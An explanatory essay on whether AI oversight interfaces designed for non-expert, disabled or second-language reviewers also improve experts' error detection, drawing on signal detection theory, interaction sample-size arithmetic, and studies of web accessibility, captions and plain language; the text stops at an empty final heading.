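# Designing AI oversight tools for the least expert reviewers, and whether experts benefit too

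## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check what an AI system produces or does and step in when something is wrong. These people are called overseers or reviewers, and the oversight interface is everything they see and use while checking. Some reviewers find the work harder than others because they know little about the subject, have a disability or read in a second language. One design idea is that an interface built for these reviewers will also help experts catch more errors. This resembles the curb-cut effect, in which a feature made for disabled people also benefits others. For example, ramps cut into kerbs for wheelchairs also help people with prams and suitcases.

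The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to a decision process does not guarantee better outcomes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists the interface among the factors that determine whether oversight succeeds, along with the overseers' skills and the time and authority their organisation gives them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee them effectively, from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A separate clause requires high-risk systems to meet EU accessibility rules. Neither provision establishes whether accessible design makes oversight more effective.

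### One report, four reviewers

Suppose an AI system drafts a ten-page report for a hospital on dosing a drug for patients with weak kidneys. One dose is ten times too high, and one paragraph misreads a chart. Four people check the draft.

A kidney specialist knows the usual dose and may notice a wrong one immediately. A hospital administrator with no medical training can only compare the number with another source. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans, many of whom reported checking AI output, for example against other online resources. A blind pharmacist listens to the draft through a screen reader, software that turns the contents of a screen into speech or braille. The pharmacist knows the dose as well as the specialist does, but the chart is an image without a description. Another kidney specialist,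 who trained in Japanese, reads the English draft slowly and may not notice that it has "need not exceed" instead of "must not exceed".

Lacking expertise, being disabled and reading in a second language are therefore different obstacles. In oversight, an expert is someone who knows enough about the task to judge the output unaided, so the pharmacist and the Japanese specialist both qualify. There are many real reviewers like them. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, followed 16 programmers with 1 to 21 years of experience as they supervised an AI coding assistant through screen readers. During a set task, the programmers spent more time reviewing the assistant's responses than on anything else, an average of 11.7 minutes out of about 38 minutes of their own work. One participant with ten years of experience read a message reporting success while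 another window showed an error, and discovered the failure only after the interviewer stepped in. More programming knowledge would not have helped, because the error was in a window the participant had not opened.

The best-documented disadvantage for second-language readers is that reading takes them longer. In *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists who had published in English as first author. Among those with only one English paper, scientists from countries with moderate English proficiency needed an estimated 46.6% more time than native speakers to read a paper in English, and those from countries with low proficiency needed 90.8% more. A gap remained even among researchers well into their careers. These estimates are based on self-reported reading times and don't show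 whether slower readers miss more errors, but a slower reviewer with a fixed hour per report will get through less of it.

One reviewer can also face several obstacles at once. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) reports interviews with 19 blind and low-vision users of AI tools, who found checking easiest when they already knew the subject. One had caught a wrong measurement because they knew the field, although the system gave no warning. A blind administrator would lack that knowledge and also be unable to see the chart.

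Sighted, English-speaking specialists also have difficulties. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Participants often went through the answers one at a time, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer account of their responsibilities and more insight into how the system reached its grades. So experts can also benefit from a better interface, although the improvements that help them may not be the ones the administrator needs.

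In the hospital, the interface includes the draft's wording and layout, explanations of how the system arrived at a dose, links to the studies behind it, flags (automatic marks on passages that may contain an error), a record of the searches and calculations the system ran, and the controls for accepting, correcting or rejecting the draft. Gaube and colleagues give a useful way to see where these parts can fail. A reviewer finds a problem only if the relevant cue is available and the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. The pharmacist could interpret the chart, but it is not available. The Japanese specialist has the warning on the page but may not notice what is wrong with it. The administrator sees the wrong dose but cannot interpret it.

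A part can be present and still be of little use to one of the four. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) makes this point about an AI tool that answers blind readers' questions about scientific documents. The tool's references let readers inspect the underlying records, but being able to open a data file or the original PDF does not make it a practical check for someone who cannot see it. Checking by ear is also slow. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind users describe carrying out each step an AI system suggested, listening to the result and often retracing their steps, so tasks that take a sighted person seconds took them minutes. Reviewers who find an error still have to act on it, and Dey and colleagues' participants encountered unlabelled buttons and answers they could hear but not copy.

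### Three versions of the claim

"Designing for the least expert helps experts too" can mean at least three things. The strong version is that the new interface improves experts' own error detection. The no-harm version is that the least expert reviewers improve and experts do as well as before. The average version is that the group's average error detection rises, even if experts do worse.

The three versions justify different decisions. If the strong version holds, a hospital whose reviewers are all specialists should still adopt the design. If only the no-harm version holds, that hospital gains nothing, but one with a mixed staff can give everyone the same interface and save the cost of building two. The average version is compatible with experts getting worse, in which case the hospital might do better to leave its specialists on the old interface. The strong version implies that experts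 are not harmed, and if experts are not harmed and everyone else gains, the average rises. Neither implication holds in reverse.

A description of the chart will help the blind pharmacist, who is an expert, but if that counted as proof, the strong version would be true almost by definition. A more informative test is whether the description also helps the sighted specialist, who never had the obstacle it removes.

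Expertise also depends on the task. The specialist who can judge a dose may be unable to judge the statistical model behind it, and as AI systems take on harder work, fewer people can judge their output unaided. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge on their own. This research often uses non-experts as judges, so its results apply more directly to the administrator than to the specialist.

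### Access features and guidance

Designs for the least expert reviewers usually combine access features with guidance. An access feature removes an obstacle to perceiving, reading or operating something, without adding a judgement about it. Examples include labelled buttons, headings that a screen reader can jump between, and a sound that marks a changed line. Guidance supplies knowledge or judgement that the user may lack, such as a checklist for dosing reports, a hint to compare the dose with the patient's kidney function, or a flag on a suspicious number.

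The two will probably affect experts differently. A specialist who can see the chart can skip its text description, so the description probably won't affect how well they detect errors, or will help slightly if it contains a detail they missed. The drawbacks are clutter and interruption. Some of Chen and colleagues' programmers liked having the assistant's replies read aloud automatically, but others found it disruptive, and one had to replay a sentence because progress announcements kept interrupting. Making such features optional, as Chen and colleagues recommend, removes most of these drawbacks.

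Guidance, by contrast, can duplicate or contradict what the expert already knows. A hint to check kidney function gives the specialist no new information and takes time to read. If the hint is wrong, or if the tool fails to flag the bad dose, the specialist may defer to the tool despite knowing better. This is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output or advice when it is wrong. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of this tendency, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Educational psychologists have studied a related pattern, the expertise reversal effect, in which help that improves novices' learning or performance lowers that of experts.

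On this reasoning, access features should usually satisfy the no-harm version of the claim and occasionally the strong version, whereas guidance should help non-experts most and may hinder experts somewhat. This prediction could be wrong, because tired specialists also overlook misplaced decimal points, and a good flag would catch some of them. Still, the reasoning implies that a success with access features, such as captions that hearing viewers also like, is weak evidence about hints and flags.

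Some elements are hard to classify. Describing a chart, for example, requires a judgement about which trend to mention. Simplifying can also remove information that a checker needs. In Chen and colleagues' study, a coding assistant offered screen-reader users a plain-text view of its responses. Many preferred this view, but one participant found that it showed the changed code without naming the changed files.

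### Measuring error detection

Error detection means rejecting wrong outputs while accepting right ones. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that oversight cannot be effective without it, and propose studying it with signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence. The theory separates two things that a count of caught errors combines: discrimination, or how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias, the reviewer's general tendency to reject or accept.

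The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Over-reliance shows up as a low hit rate. But a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate and no over-reliance, and is useless as a check. A test therefore has to include right outputs as well as wrong ones. A study that reports only hits, or only over-reliance, can't show how well reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones.

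The usual measure of discrimination is d-prime:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0. Medical studies often use Youden's index instead, which is sensitivity (the hit rate) plus specificity (the share of right outputs that the reviewer accepts) minus 1. This equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance.

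Suppose the specialist gets a new interface, and their hit rate rises from 80% to 90% while their false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 25%.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old interface | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.70 |
| New interface | 90% | 25% | 1.96 | 0.65 |
| Old interface, stricter reviewer | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | 0.70 |

In a draft with 20 wrong statements and 80 right ones, the specialist caught 16 errors and rejected 8 sound statements with the old interface. With the new interface, the specialist catches 18 errors and rejects 20 sound statements. The specialist catches more errors, but both measures of discrimination have fallen. As the last row of the table shows, if the specialist had kept the old interface and simply become more suspicious, the theory's standard assumption (two normal curves of equal spread) implies that a 90% hit rate would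 have come with a false-alarm rate of 20%, rather than the 25% seen with the new interface.

A hospital may still like the result, since missing an overdose is far worse than checking an order twice unnecessarily. But it could have gotten the extra rejections at a lower cost by telling its reviewers to be stricter.

Design can change these measures. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that used signal detection theory to study how people validate information an AI system has extracted. Both the information participants received beforehand and the way the interface presented information during the task significantly changed how well they detected errors.

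### How an average can hide a loss

Testing the average version of the claim can hide harm to experts, though it seems the natural version to test because a researcher can recruit reviewers of every kind and compare two means. If 90 non-experts and 10 experts each check material containing 20 errors, the non-experts might catch 8 errors each with the old interface and 11 with the new one, while the experts go from 16 to 14. The mean over all 100 reviewers then rises by more than a quarter, from 8.8 to 11.3. Someone who saw only the mean would recommend the new interface to everyone, even though every expert does worse with it. This pattern has also appeared in practice with automatic flags.

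How much this matters depends on which reviewers check which outputs. The mean of 11.3 applies to an organisation that hands out work evenly, so that experts see a tenth of it, but many organisations do not work this way. Gaube and colleagues describe arrangements in which an operator monitors single outputs and a domain expert reviews the borderline cases. All the hard cases then go to the experts, who do worse with the new interface. They miss 6 errors in 20 instead of 4, and there may be no one checking their work afterwards.

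With the new interface, non-experts catch 3 more of every 20 errors that go to them, and experts catch 2 fewer. If these rates are the same for all cases, the interface reduces the total number of errors caught once experts handle more than 60% of them. That threshold could be lower if errors are weighted by the harm they would do, since the cases that reach experts are often those with the most at stake. Sending the hard cases to non-experts would not solve the hospital's problem either, because experts using the new interface still catch 14 of every 20 errors, while non-experts catch 11.

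### The two-by-two trial

Testing the three versions separately requires a trial with four groups: experts and non-experts, each randomly assigned the old or the new interface. The gain among experts tests the strong version. Testing the no-harm version requires setting a limit in advance on how much experts may lose, such as half an error in 20, and collecting enough data to rule out a larger loss. A small trial that finds no significant difference among experts does not rule out harm to them. The average gain over everyone, which statisticians call the main effect, tests the average version. The difference between the experts' and non-experts' gains, called the interaction, shows whether the design works differently for experts.

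The full trial needs to test both experts and non-experts, with and without the new interface. Testing only non-experts would miss any harm to experts, and testing only experts would not show whether the design helps the non-experts it was built for. If both groups used only the new interface, the results would mostly confirm that experts know more. Even the full trial has a limit, because researchers cannot assign expertise at random. Experts may also be older, busier or more cautious, and any of these could explain why one group gains more than the other. Experts who already catch 19 errors in 20 have almost no room to improve, so the test material has to be hard enough for them without being too hard for non-experts.

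The larger difficulty is the number of participants needed. Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives the arithmetic for a trial with N people split evenly among the four groups, where scores have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect compares two halves of the sample, and its standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimate) is 2σ/√N. The interaction combines four quarters, each with its own noise, so its standard error is twice as large, at 4σ/√N. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect therefore takes four times as many participants, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of N.

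If the interaction is as large as the main effect, the trial needs about four times as many people to detect the interaction as to detect the main effect. In Gelman's example, one group gains 30 and the other gains 10, so the average gain and the difference are both 20. If the gains are 25 and 15, the difference is half the average and the trial needs about 16 times as many people. If they are 40 and 0, the difference is twice the average and the trial needs no extra people. It would therefore be fairly easy to recognise a design that helped non-experts greatly and experts not at all, but hard to tell whether a design that helped both groups helped one somewhat more.

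Gelman calculates that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size, and that the interactions that reach significance in such trials are estimated, on average, at more than three times their true size. *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain*, a subgroup analysis of a trial that compared rest with exercise, cites the same factor of four and treats its results as hypotheses for larger trials to test. Results from small oversight studies that happen to report experts and novices separately should also be treated as hypotheses.

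Experts are also scarce, and unequal group sizes make the interaction harder to detect. Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor*, derive the variance of the interaction (its standard error squared) as 4σ²/(p(1−p)N) when a share p of the N participants belongs to one group. This agrees with Gelman's figure when p is one half, but the variance is 2.8 times as large when one participant in ten is an expert. They recommend quota sampling, which fixes the number of people from each group before recruitment begins. In their simulations this kept the chance of detecting the interaction at the planned 80%, though it can mean turning volunteers away.

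To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of half a standard deviation, a trial needs about 125 reviewers. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between the gains of experts and non-experts, it needs about 500, half of them experts. If only one participant in ten is an expert, it needs about 1,400, including 140 experts. Adding more non-experts helps less and less, and the trial still needs at least about 125 experts however many it adds.

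## Accessibility features tested on people who do not need them

### From street ramps to a general claim

The curb-cut effect is named after kerb ramps, the first of which appeared in Kalamazoo, Michigan, in 1945, after a resident, Jack Fisher, petitioned the city. Within months Fisher reported that older people with canes, parents with pushchairs and children pulling wagons liked the ramps too, according to Magzter's *The Needs Of The Few*. In Berkeley, California, in the early 1970s, Michael Pachovas and a few other wheelchair users poured their own cement ramp one night. The city installed its first official ramp in 1972 under pressure from disabled activists, and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 required such changes nationwide.

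In *The Curb Cut Effect* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2017), the equity advocate Angela Glover Blackwell told the Berkeley story and drew the much broader conclusion that everyone gains when a country directs support to the people who need it most. Her other examples include seat-belt laws first meant for young children, and cycle lanes that also made streets safer for pedestrians. She chose cases in which the benefit had spread, so they show that it can spread but not how often it does. The essay's closest thing to a measurement is from a shopping mall in Sarasota, Florida, where nine in ten pedestrians with nothing to push or carry went out of their way to use a ramp. This shows that people preferred the ramp, but not that they walked faster or tripped less. Reviewers might likewise prefer an accessible interface without catching more errors.

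### One website in three versions

Sven Schmutz, Andreas Sonderegger and Jürgen Sauer reported an experiment in *Implementing recommendations from web accessibility guidelines* (2016), which is also the first study in Schmutz's thesis, *Disability-Friendly Website Design* (2017). They gave 61 students and recent graduates without disabilities five tasks on the website of a town in Liechtenstein, such as finding the bus to the sports centre or ordering firewood with an online form.

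Each person used one of three versions of the site, all with the same main text and pictures. The versions differed in how closely they followed the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the international standard for accessible websites. The high-conformance version had black text on white, descriptive headings, and a form that marked mistakes and suggested how to fix them. The very low version had grey text, fewer headings, no error messages, and a link for emailing an official that was labelled only "link". The low version was in between.

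Participants completed 82% of the tasks on the high version, 69% on the low one and 65% on the very low one. Tasks took an average of 117, 126 and 137 seconds respectively, and only the difference between high and very low was statistically significant. They rated the high version as more usable (3.3 out of 5, against 2.8 for both of the others) and less demanding. The low version did not differ significantly from the very low one on any measure.

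The researchers stopped any task that reached four minutes and recorded it as a failure lasting 240 seconds. If every failure was a timeout, completed tasks took about 81 seconds on average on the very low version and 90 seconds on the high one. The high version's shorter overall average would then come from fewer timeouts rather than faster completion, although its completed tasks probably included more of the hard ones.

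The tasks also suited the changes. One asked for an official's email address, which the high version showed as the link text, while the others labelled the link "contact" or "link". Another used the form, where suggested corrections are more like guidance than an access feature.

Participants had to find information but not judge whether it was right, so the outcomes did not include error detection. Better headings and links would help a reviewer find the source for a suspicious dose, but the reviewer would still have to recognise that the dose is wrong.

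Participants rated the high version 4.1 out of 5 for trustworthiness and the other two 3.7, although the content was the same. The overall effect was significant, but no two versions differed significantly from each other. The risk is that a reviewer who trusts a draft more because of its clear layout may also accept more of its statements, both right and wrong. That would lower both hits and false alarms without improving discrimination.

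### Follow-ups and a null result

Schmutz and colleagues then used the same website in two larger studies. The second study compared 55 sighted people with 55 people who had visual impairments, most of them blind. In the third study, 110 people without disabilities used either a laptop or a small tablet. Half of them were aged 19 to 30 and half were aged 55 to 82.

| Participants | Tasks completed, very low → high version | Average time per task, very low → high version |
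|---|---|---|
| First study: students | 65% → 82% | 137 s → 117 s |
| Second study: sighted | 84% → 89% | 120 s → 95 s |
| Second study: visually impaired | 58% → 75% | 260 s → 199 s |
| Third study: laptop | 89% → 95% | 84 s → 92 s |
| Third study: tablet | 75% → 82% | 125 s → 95 s |

In the second study, accessibility improved completion and time across the whole sample, and the gains did not differ significantly between the two groups. The data don't support the researchers' conclusion that sighted and visually impaired people benefited equally. Visually impaired participants gained 17 percentage points in completion and sighted participants gained 6, with a standard error of roughly 6 points for each gain. Taken alone, the sighted group's gains in completion and time are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The visually impaired group produced most of the average improvement. The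 researchers also acknowledge that a sample of 110 is small for detecting a difference between the groups' gains.

The effect shrank with each study, from 1.22 standard deviations for task completion in the first to 0.62 in the second and 0.39 in the third. Schmutz suggests that the participants' ages may explain this, since the later samples were older and more varied.

A different team, Vollenwyder, Petralito and colleagues (2023), randomly assigned 66 people with visual impairments and 65 without to an online shop with either high or very low accessibility. Their paper, *How compliance with web accessibility standards shapes the experiences of users*, reports no significant effect in either group on task completion, time or ratings. In written comments about the accessible shop, visually impaired participants described more positive experiences, while the others described fewer negative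 experiences but also fewer positive ones. With 65 sighted participants, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a moderate benefit. It would very probably have detected one as large as the completion effect in the first Schmutz study.

Vollenwyder (2022), in *Why Web Professionals Design for Accessibility*, offers two explanations: the participants were experienced web users who could work around obstacles, and online shops all work similarly. If that is right, it matters for oversight, because a specialist who checks drafts with the same tool every day is more like an experienced shopper than a student on an unfamiliar town website, and may have stopped noticing the tool's faults long ago.

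Research on designs for older people is consistent with the positive website studies. Schmutz cites four studies from 1995 to 2008 as evidence that designing for older adults can also benefit younger ones. In one, by Chadwick-Dias, McNulty and Tullis (2003), both age groups benefited from features such as consistent links, meaningful link text and titles that structured the page. These studies also examined how easily people use a system, and neither they nor the online-shop experiment asked participants to detect errors in what they read.

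### Captions and comprehension

Researchers have studied captions far more. *Video Captions Benefit Everyone* (Gernsbacher, 2015) cites more than 100 studies of their benefits for comprehension, attention and memory. In one of them, Nugent (1983) randomly assigned more than 30 deaf and nearly 100 hearing children to four groups. The first watched a video with sound and captions, the second watched without captions, the third read only the captions and the fourth saw nothing. Captions raised scores on a 23-question comprehension test, and the gain did not differ significantly between deaf and hearing children. Gernsbacher concludes that both benefited equally, but with only about eight deaf children in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

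Learning & the Brain's *Video Captions Benefit Everyone*, a post for teachers, disputes the claim that captions help everyone. It reports finding no objective tests of typical schoolchildren watching videos in their own language, but Nugent's hearing children seem to fit that description. The post is more persuasive about a 2010 study by Linebarger and colleagues, which Gernsbacher cites as a success. Captions helped young children at risk of reading difficulties to recognise words, but the other children recognised fewer words with captions on. This is plausibly because captions repeat what the narrator says. A fluent reader gets ahead of the voice and has to keep going back, and looks away from the picture while reading.

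For capable adults the results are more encouraging. Gernsbacher cites experiments in which highly literate adults remembered more brand names from captioned advertisements and college students remembered more from captioned lectures. *Closed captions, transcripts aid learning for almost all students* (2016) describes a survey of 2,124 students in which 98.6% called captions helpful. But students can like captions without learning more from them, and neither result shows that captions help people detect errors, since someone who remembers a lecture well may also remember its mistakes without recognizing them.

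### When the gains should be largest

The usual explanation for these benefits is that access features save effort. Reading grey text or guessing where a link leads takes attention and time, and removing this work leaves more of both for the task. If so, people without disabilities should gain most when their attention is limited or conditions are poor, for example in glare or noise, on a small screen or at the end of a long shift. Expert reviewers work in these conditions too. W3C, which publishes the guidelines, similarly predicts in *Introduction to Web Accessibility* that accessible design especially helps older users and people in different situations or on different devices.

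Some of the website results fit the prediction. In the first Schmutz study, the high-accessibility version lowered ratings of mental demand from 13.5 to 9.6 out of 20 and effort from 12.4 to 8.2. In the third study, accessibility saved about 30 seconds per task on the tablet but no time on the laptop. Against the prediction, the gain in completed tasks was about the same on both devices, and older participants did not benefit more than younger ones. On laptops, older participants took longer with the accessible version (120 seconds against 101), though they also completed more tasks. None of these experiments varied glare, noise or fatigue, so the prediction remains untested for the conditions a tired specialist would face.

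People with and without disabilities also share only some obstacles. Schmutz describes a small study by Petrie and Kheir (2007) in which six blind and six sighted people used the same two websites. Only about 15% of the problems they reported affected both groups. Fixing a problem that only blind users have would do little for a sighted reviewer.

An access feature that saves effort can help catch more errors only if the reviewer puts that effort into checking. Suppose the kidney specialist has an hour for the draft and spends 40 minutes finding passages in the cited studies and 20 minutes judging them. Better headings and links that cut the searching by a quarter would free 10 minutes, enough to raise the judging time from 20 minutes to 30. If the specialist uses those minutes to compare more doses, error detection may improve. If they finish early instead, the hospital saves time but catches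 no more errors. A trial could separate better detection from faster work by giving all reviewers the same fixed time and counting hits and false alarms.

### Access without wider benefit

Promoting access features for their benefits to everyone can harm disabled people. The law scholar Blake Reid warned in 2022 about "accessibility without disability". If an organisation pays for a feature because it helps the majority, the feature loses its justification when a test like the online-shop experiment finds no such benefit. The organisation will also favour the features that most people notice. Schmutz and colleagues note that three of their changes did not affect sighted participants: text descriptions of images, text that could be enlarged without being cut off, and a consistent order of links for screen readers. A manager who ranked features by general benefit would cut these first.

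A second danger is that one design for everyone replaces adjustments for individuals. No single layout is likely to suit all 55 visually impaired people in the second study. Twenty-three combined a screen reader with a braille device, 14 used a screen reader alone, 10 used a magnifier, 5 used a screen reader with a magnifier, and 3 used no assistive tool.

Blackwell's argument is politically useful because it counters the suspicion that helping one group must hurt another. But access features can be justified without it. Pachovas and his friends poured cement so that they could cross the street, and they would have had the same reason if no pushchair had ever used the ramp. In the hospital, the blind pharmacist is a qualified reviewer, but the hospital can't use that expertise when a chart has no description. Describing the chart is worthwhile even if it doesn't help the sighted specialist.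 The hospital still needs to know whether the change harms anyone else's checking, which is the no-harm version of the claim.

EU law also requires accessibility regardless of whether it benefits other users. Article 16 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, who develop them or market them under their own name, to ensure that the systems meet the accessibility requirements of two EU directives. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed this duty, along with the other high-risk rules, until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It is less clear how far the duty covers internal tools for staff, because one directive covers the websites and apps of public bodies and the other mainly covers consumer products and services.

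Individual adjustments have a separate legal basis in the EU's Employment Equality Directive of 2000, which requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for a disabled worker unless the burden would be disproportionate. That could include adapting the review tool to one pharmacist's braille display, even if nobody else used the adaptation.

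## Plain wording for expert and second-language readers

Because every reviewer has to read the draft, plainer wording could help both the hospital administrator, who lacks medical training, and the specialist who reads English slowly. Specialists who are native speakers would read the same text, so it also matters whether plain wording helps or hinders them.

### What simplification changes

Writers who simplify a text usually change several things together. In *Improving Reading in Adolescents and Adults With High-Functioning Autism*, Cerga-Pashoja, Gaete and colleagues (2019) tested Open Book, a program that rewrites documents for autistic readers. It breaks up long sentences, defines rare words or swaps them for common ones, spells out abbreviations, replaces idioms and clarifies what pronouns refer to. The 243 autistic participants answered an average of 11.2 questions correctly after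 reading simplified texts and 10.0 after reading originals. Clinical teams edited the program's output before the test, so the result doesn't show how well automatic simplification works alone.

Most of these changes affect a text's sentence structure and word choice. A writer can also simplify a text by removing content, such as an exception or the details of a method. This is a more serious change for a checker, who cannot find errors in content that has been removed.

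Sentence structure can slow down even a reader who knows the subject. Suppose the hospital's draft says, "The daily dose, meaning the total of all tablets and injections given in any 24 hours, must not exceed 10 mg." The reader has to keep "the daily dose" in mind through 13 words of definition before reaching the limit. Linguists call this structure centre-embedding. A plainer version would put the limit in one sentence and the definition in the next, without losing anything. A specialist may benefit from this version too, because knowing about kidneys doesn't make the original easier to hold in memory.

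Replacing technical terms is less likely to help experts. "Creatinine clearance" is a specific measure of how fast the kidneys remove a waste product from the blood. If a writer replaces that term with "how well the kidneys work", a specialist has to wonder which measure the writer meant.

Cutting words can also make a message harder to understand. *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) describes a 1976 NASA experiment in which pilots listened to synthesised warnings. The pilots responded about a second sooner to full sentences such as "The fuel pressure is low" than to two-word messages such as "fuel low", even though the sentences took longer to play. Some said the extra words gave them more time to understand the important ones.

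### Lawyers and legalese

Some of the best evidence about experts comes from contracts. Eric Martínez, Frank Mollica and Edward Gibson (2023) gave 105 US lawyers contract excerpts in plain English and in "legalese", the traditional style of legal documents, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. They had already given the same tasks to people without legal training in *What did I sign?* (2022), which found that centre-embedding harmed recall more than some other features of legal writing.

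Both groups understood and remembered more of the plain versions. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Gibson's department, gives approximate figures for how much of the content readers recalled:

| | Legalese | Plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 38% | 45–50% |
| Lawyers | 45% | more than 50% |

Lawyers reading legalese remembered about as much as laypeople reading plain English. For recall, then, wording that suited untrained readers also helped trained ones. The figures are too rough to show which group gained more. A second group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain excerpts as better written and equally enforceable.

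In *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* (Adams Drafting), Ken Adams, who wrote a manual on contract drafting, criticises the experiment's design because he thinks the legalese was unusually bad. The pair of excerpts he examined included the word "scienter", a legal term for knowing that an act is wrong. Adams found it in only 13 contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, while 3,742 contained "negligence". He regards the "simple" excerpt as ordinary legalese. If the other excerpts were similar, a lawyer reviewing a typical contract might gain less from a rewrite than the experiment suggests, although a plain version might have helped more than the "simple" one did.

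Adams also objects that the researchers write about lawyers as if they all reacted alike, when he has met many staunch traditionalists. Some lawyers could have remembered less of the plain version even though the average rose by a few percentage points.

Adams's most important point for oversight is that the excerpts left out phrases such as "indemnify and hold harmless", which lead to disputes. Many lawyers would hesitate to give up such phrases because they believe the exact words have legal consequences. Adams accepts that the experiment could not have included them, since the plain version would arguably have meant something different. But a reviewer looking for errors in a contract needs to see exactly these phrases.

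As with captions, better recall isn't evidence of better error detection. Remembering more might help a reviewer notice that clause 14 contradicts clause 3, but the researchers did not test this.

### Consent forms and reading grades

In *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*, Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues (2024) rewrote parts of a consent form for a trial of two bowel-cancer drugs and tested both versions on 192 adults in the US state of Georgia. The rewrite lowered the reading level from school grade 12.3 to 8.2, by a formula based on word and sentence length. Participants judged whether 15 statements about the form were true or false. They got an average of 9.15 right with the original and 10.53 with the rewrite, a gain of 0.68 standard deviations. Guessing alone would give an average of 7.5, so the number of answers people knew may have risen from about three to about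 six.

The gain did not depend significantly on working memory or on vocabulary, which the researchers used as a proxy for reading skill. Their estimates suggest that readers with a vocabulary one standard deviation above average gained at least half as much as the average reader.

This seems encouraging for expert reviewers, but everyone read the original first and then answered the same questions again after reading the rewrite. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice, which could help strong and weak readers alike and might also explain why reading skill made no difference. The size of the gain is uncertain too, because the published scores for the four parts of the rewritten form add up to 9.69 instead of 10.53. The researchers also did not measure medical knowledge, which is what would make someone an expert on this form.

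About 15% of participants scored lower with the rewrite. That doesn't necessarily mean the rewrite confused them, because guessing on a true-or-false test makes scores vary by chance.

The rewrite left out details that an oncologist could use to check the form for errors. The section on the purpose of the study shrank from 416 words to 203. The original explained that one drug interferes with how cancer cells use glutamine, a molecule that cells need to survive, and that the other blocks EGFR, a protein on the surface of cells. In the rewrite, the two drugs "block different parts of a cancer cell's growth". The section also lost its description of a biopsy, two scans and a blood test. If the original had named the wrong protein, an oncologist could have caught the mistake there but not in the rewrite, which doesn't name the protein.

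Two oncologists compared the versions and judged the rewrite accurate and complete. They may have been right about what patients need, but a text can meet those needs and still omit the details that would reveal an error.

*The Readability Study* (Mac, Ayre and colleagues, 2024), a much larger trial, randomly assigned 2,235 Australian adults to read the same information about sciatica and knee osteoarthritis at a grade 8, 10, 12 or 14 level. To lower the grade, the researchers shortened sentences, replaced long words and added some bullet points. Average knowledge scores were 9.0, 9.1, 8.9 and 9.1 out of 14, and readers did not find the grade 8 text significantly easier than the grade 14 text. People with low health literacy scored about two points below those with high health literacy, and simpler text did not narrow the gap.

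The researchers planned for a 95% chance of detecting even a small effect, so the result is strong evidence that lowering the reading grade level does little by itself, at least for readers like these. Most spoke English at home, and they may have read less carefully than patients would. The result also suggests that much of the gain in the consent-form study came from something other than shorter words and sentences, such as practice or removing difficult content.

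It is compatible with the findings on legalese, because grade formulas ignore sentence structure. Mac and colleagues point out that the formulas also ignore how familiar the words are and how clearly the ideas are connected. For example, splitting "We halved the dose because the patient's kidney function had fallen" in two and dropping "because" lowers the grade, but the reader then has to guess whether the fall in kidney function was the reason for the lower dose. A hospital that only instructs its AI system to write at grade 8 has little reason to expect better checking.

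### When knowledgeable readers benefit from gaps

Spelling out such connections helps some readers more than others. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996), Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch and colleagues gave schoolchildren different versions of a biology text. The more coherent versions defined terms, clarified what pronouns referred to and stated how the ideas fitted together. Pupils who knew little about the subject did better with coherent text, but those who knew more did better with the least coherent version on inference and problem-solving tasks, though not on simple recall. According to Editing Research's *How less clarity could improve active processing* (2022), the researchers' explanation is that overly explicit writing prevents readers from actively processing the material.

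This is a reason not to explain everything to specialists, who also have to spend time reading explanations they don't need. But the knowledgeable readers in this experiment were schoolchildren who were learning from a text rather than checking it. In a later study, O'Reilly and McNamara (2007) found that knowledgeable students who were also skilled readers did better with the coherent version. Most professional reviewers are probably more like these skilled readers.

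Leaving gaps in an AI system's draft to keep specialists alert would also hide errors. If the draft halves a dose without giving a reason, the specialist may think of a good one and move on. Including the reason would give the specialist a chance to notice if it is wrong.

### Aircraft mechanics reading English as a second language

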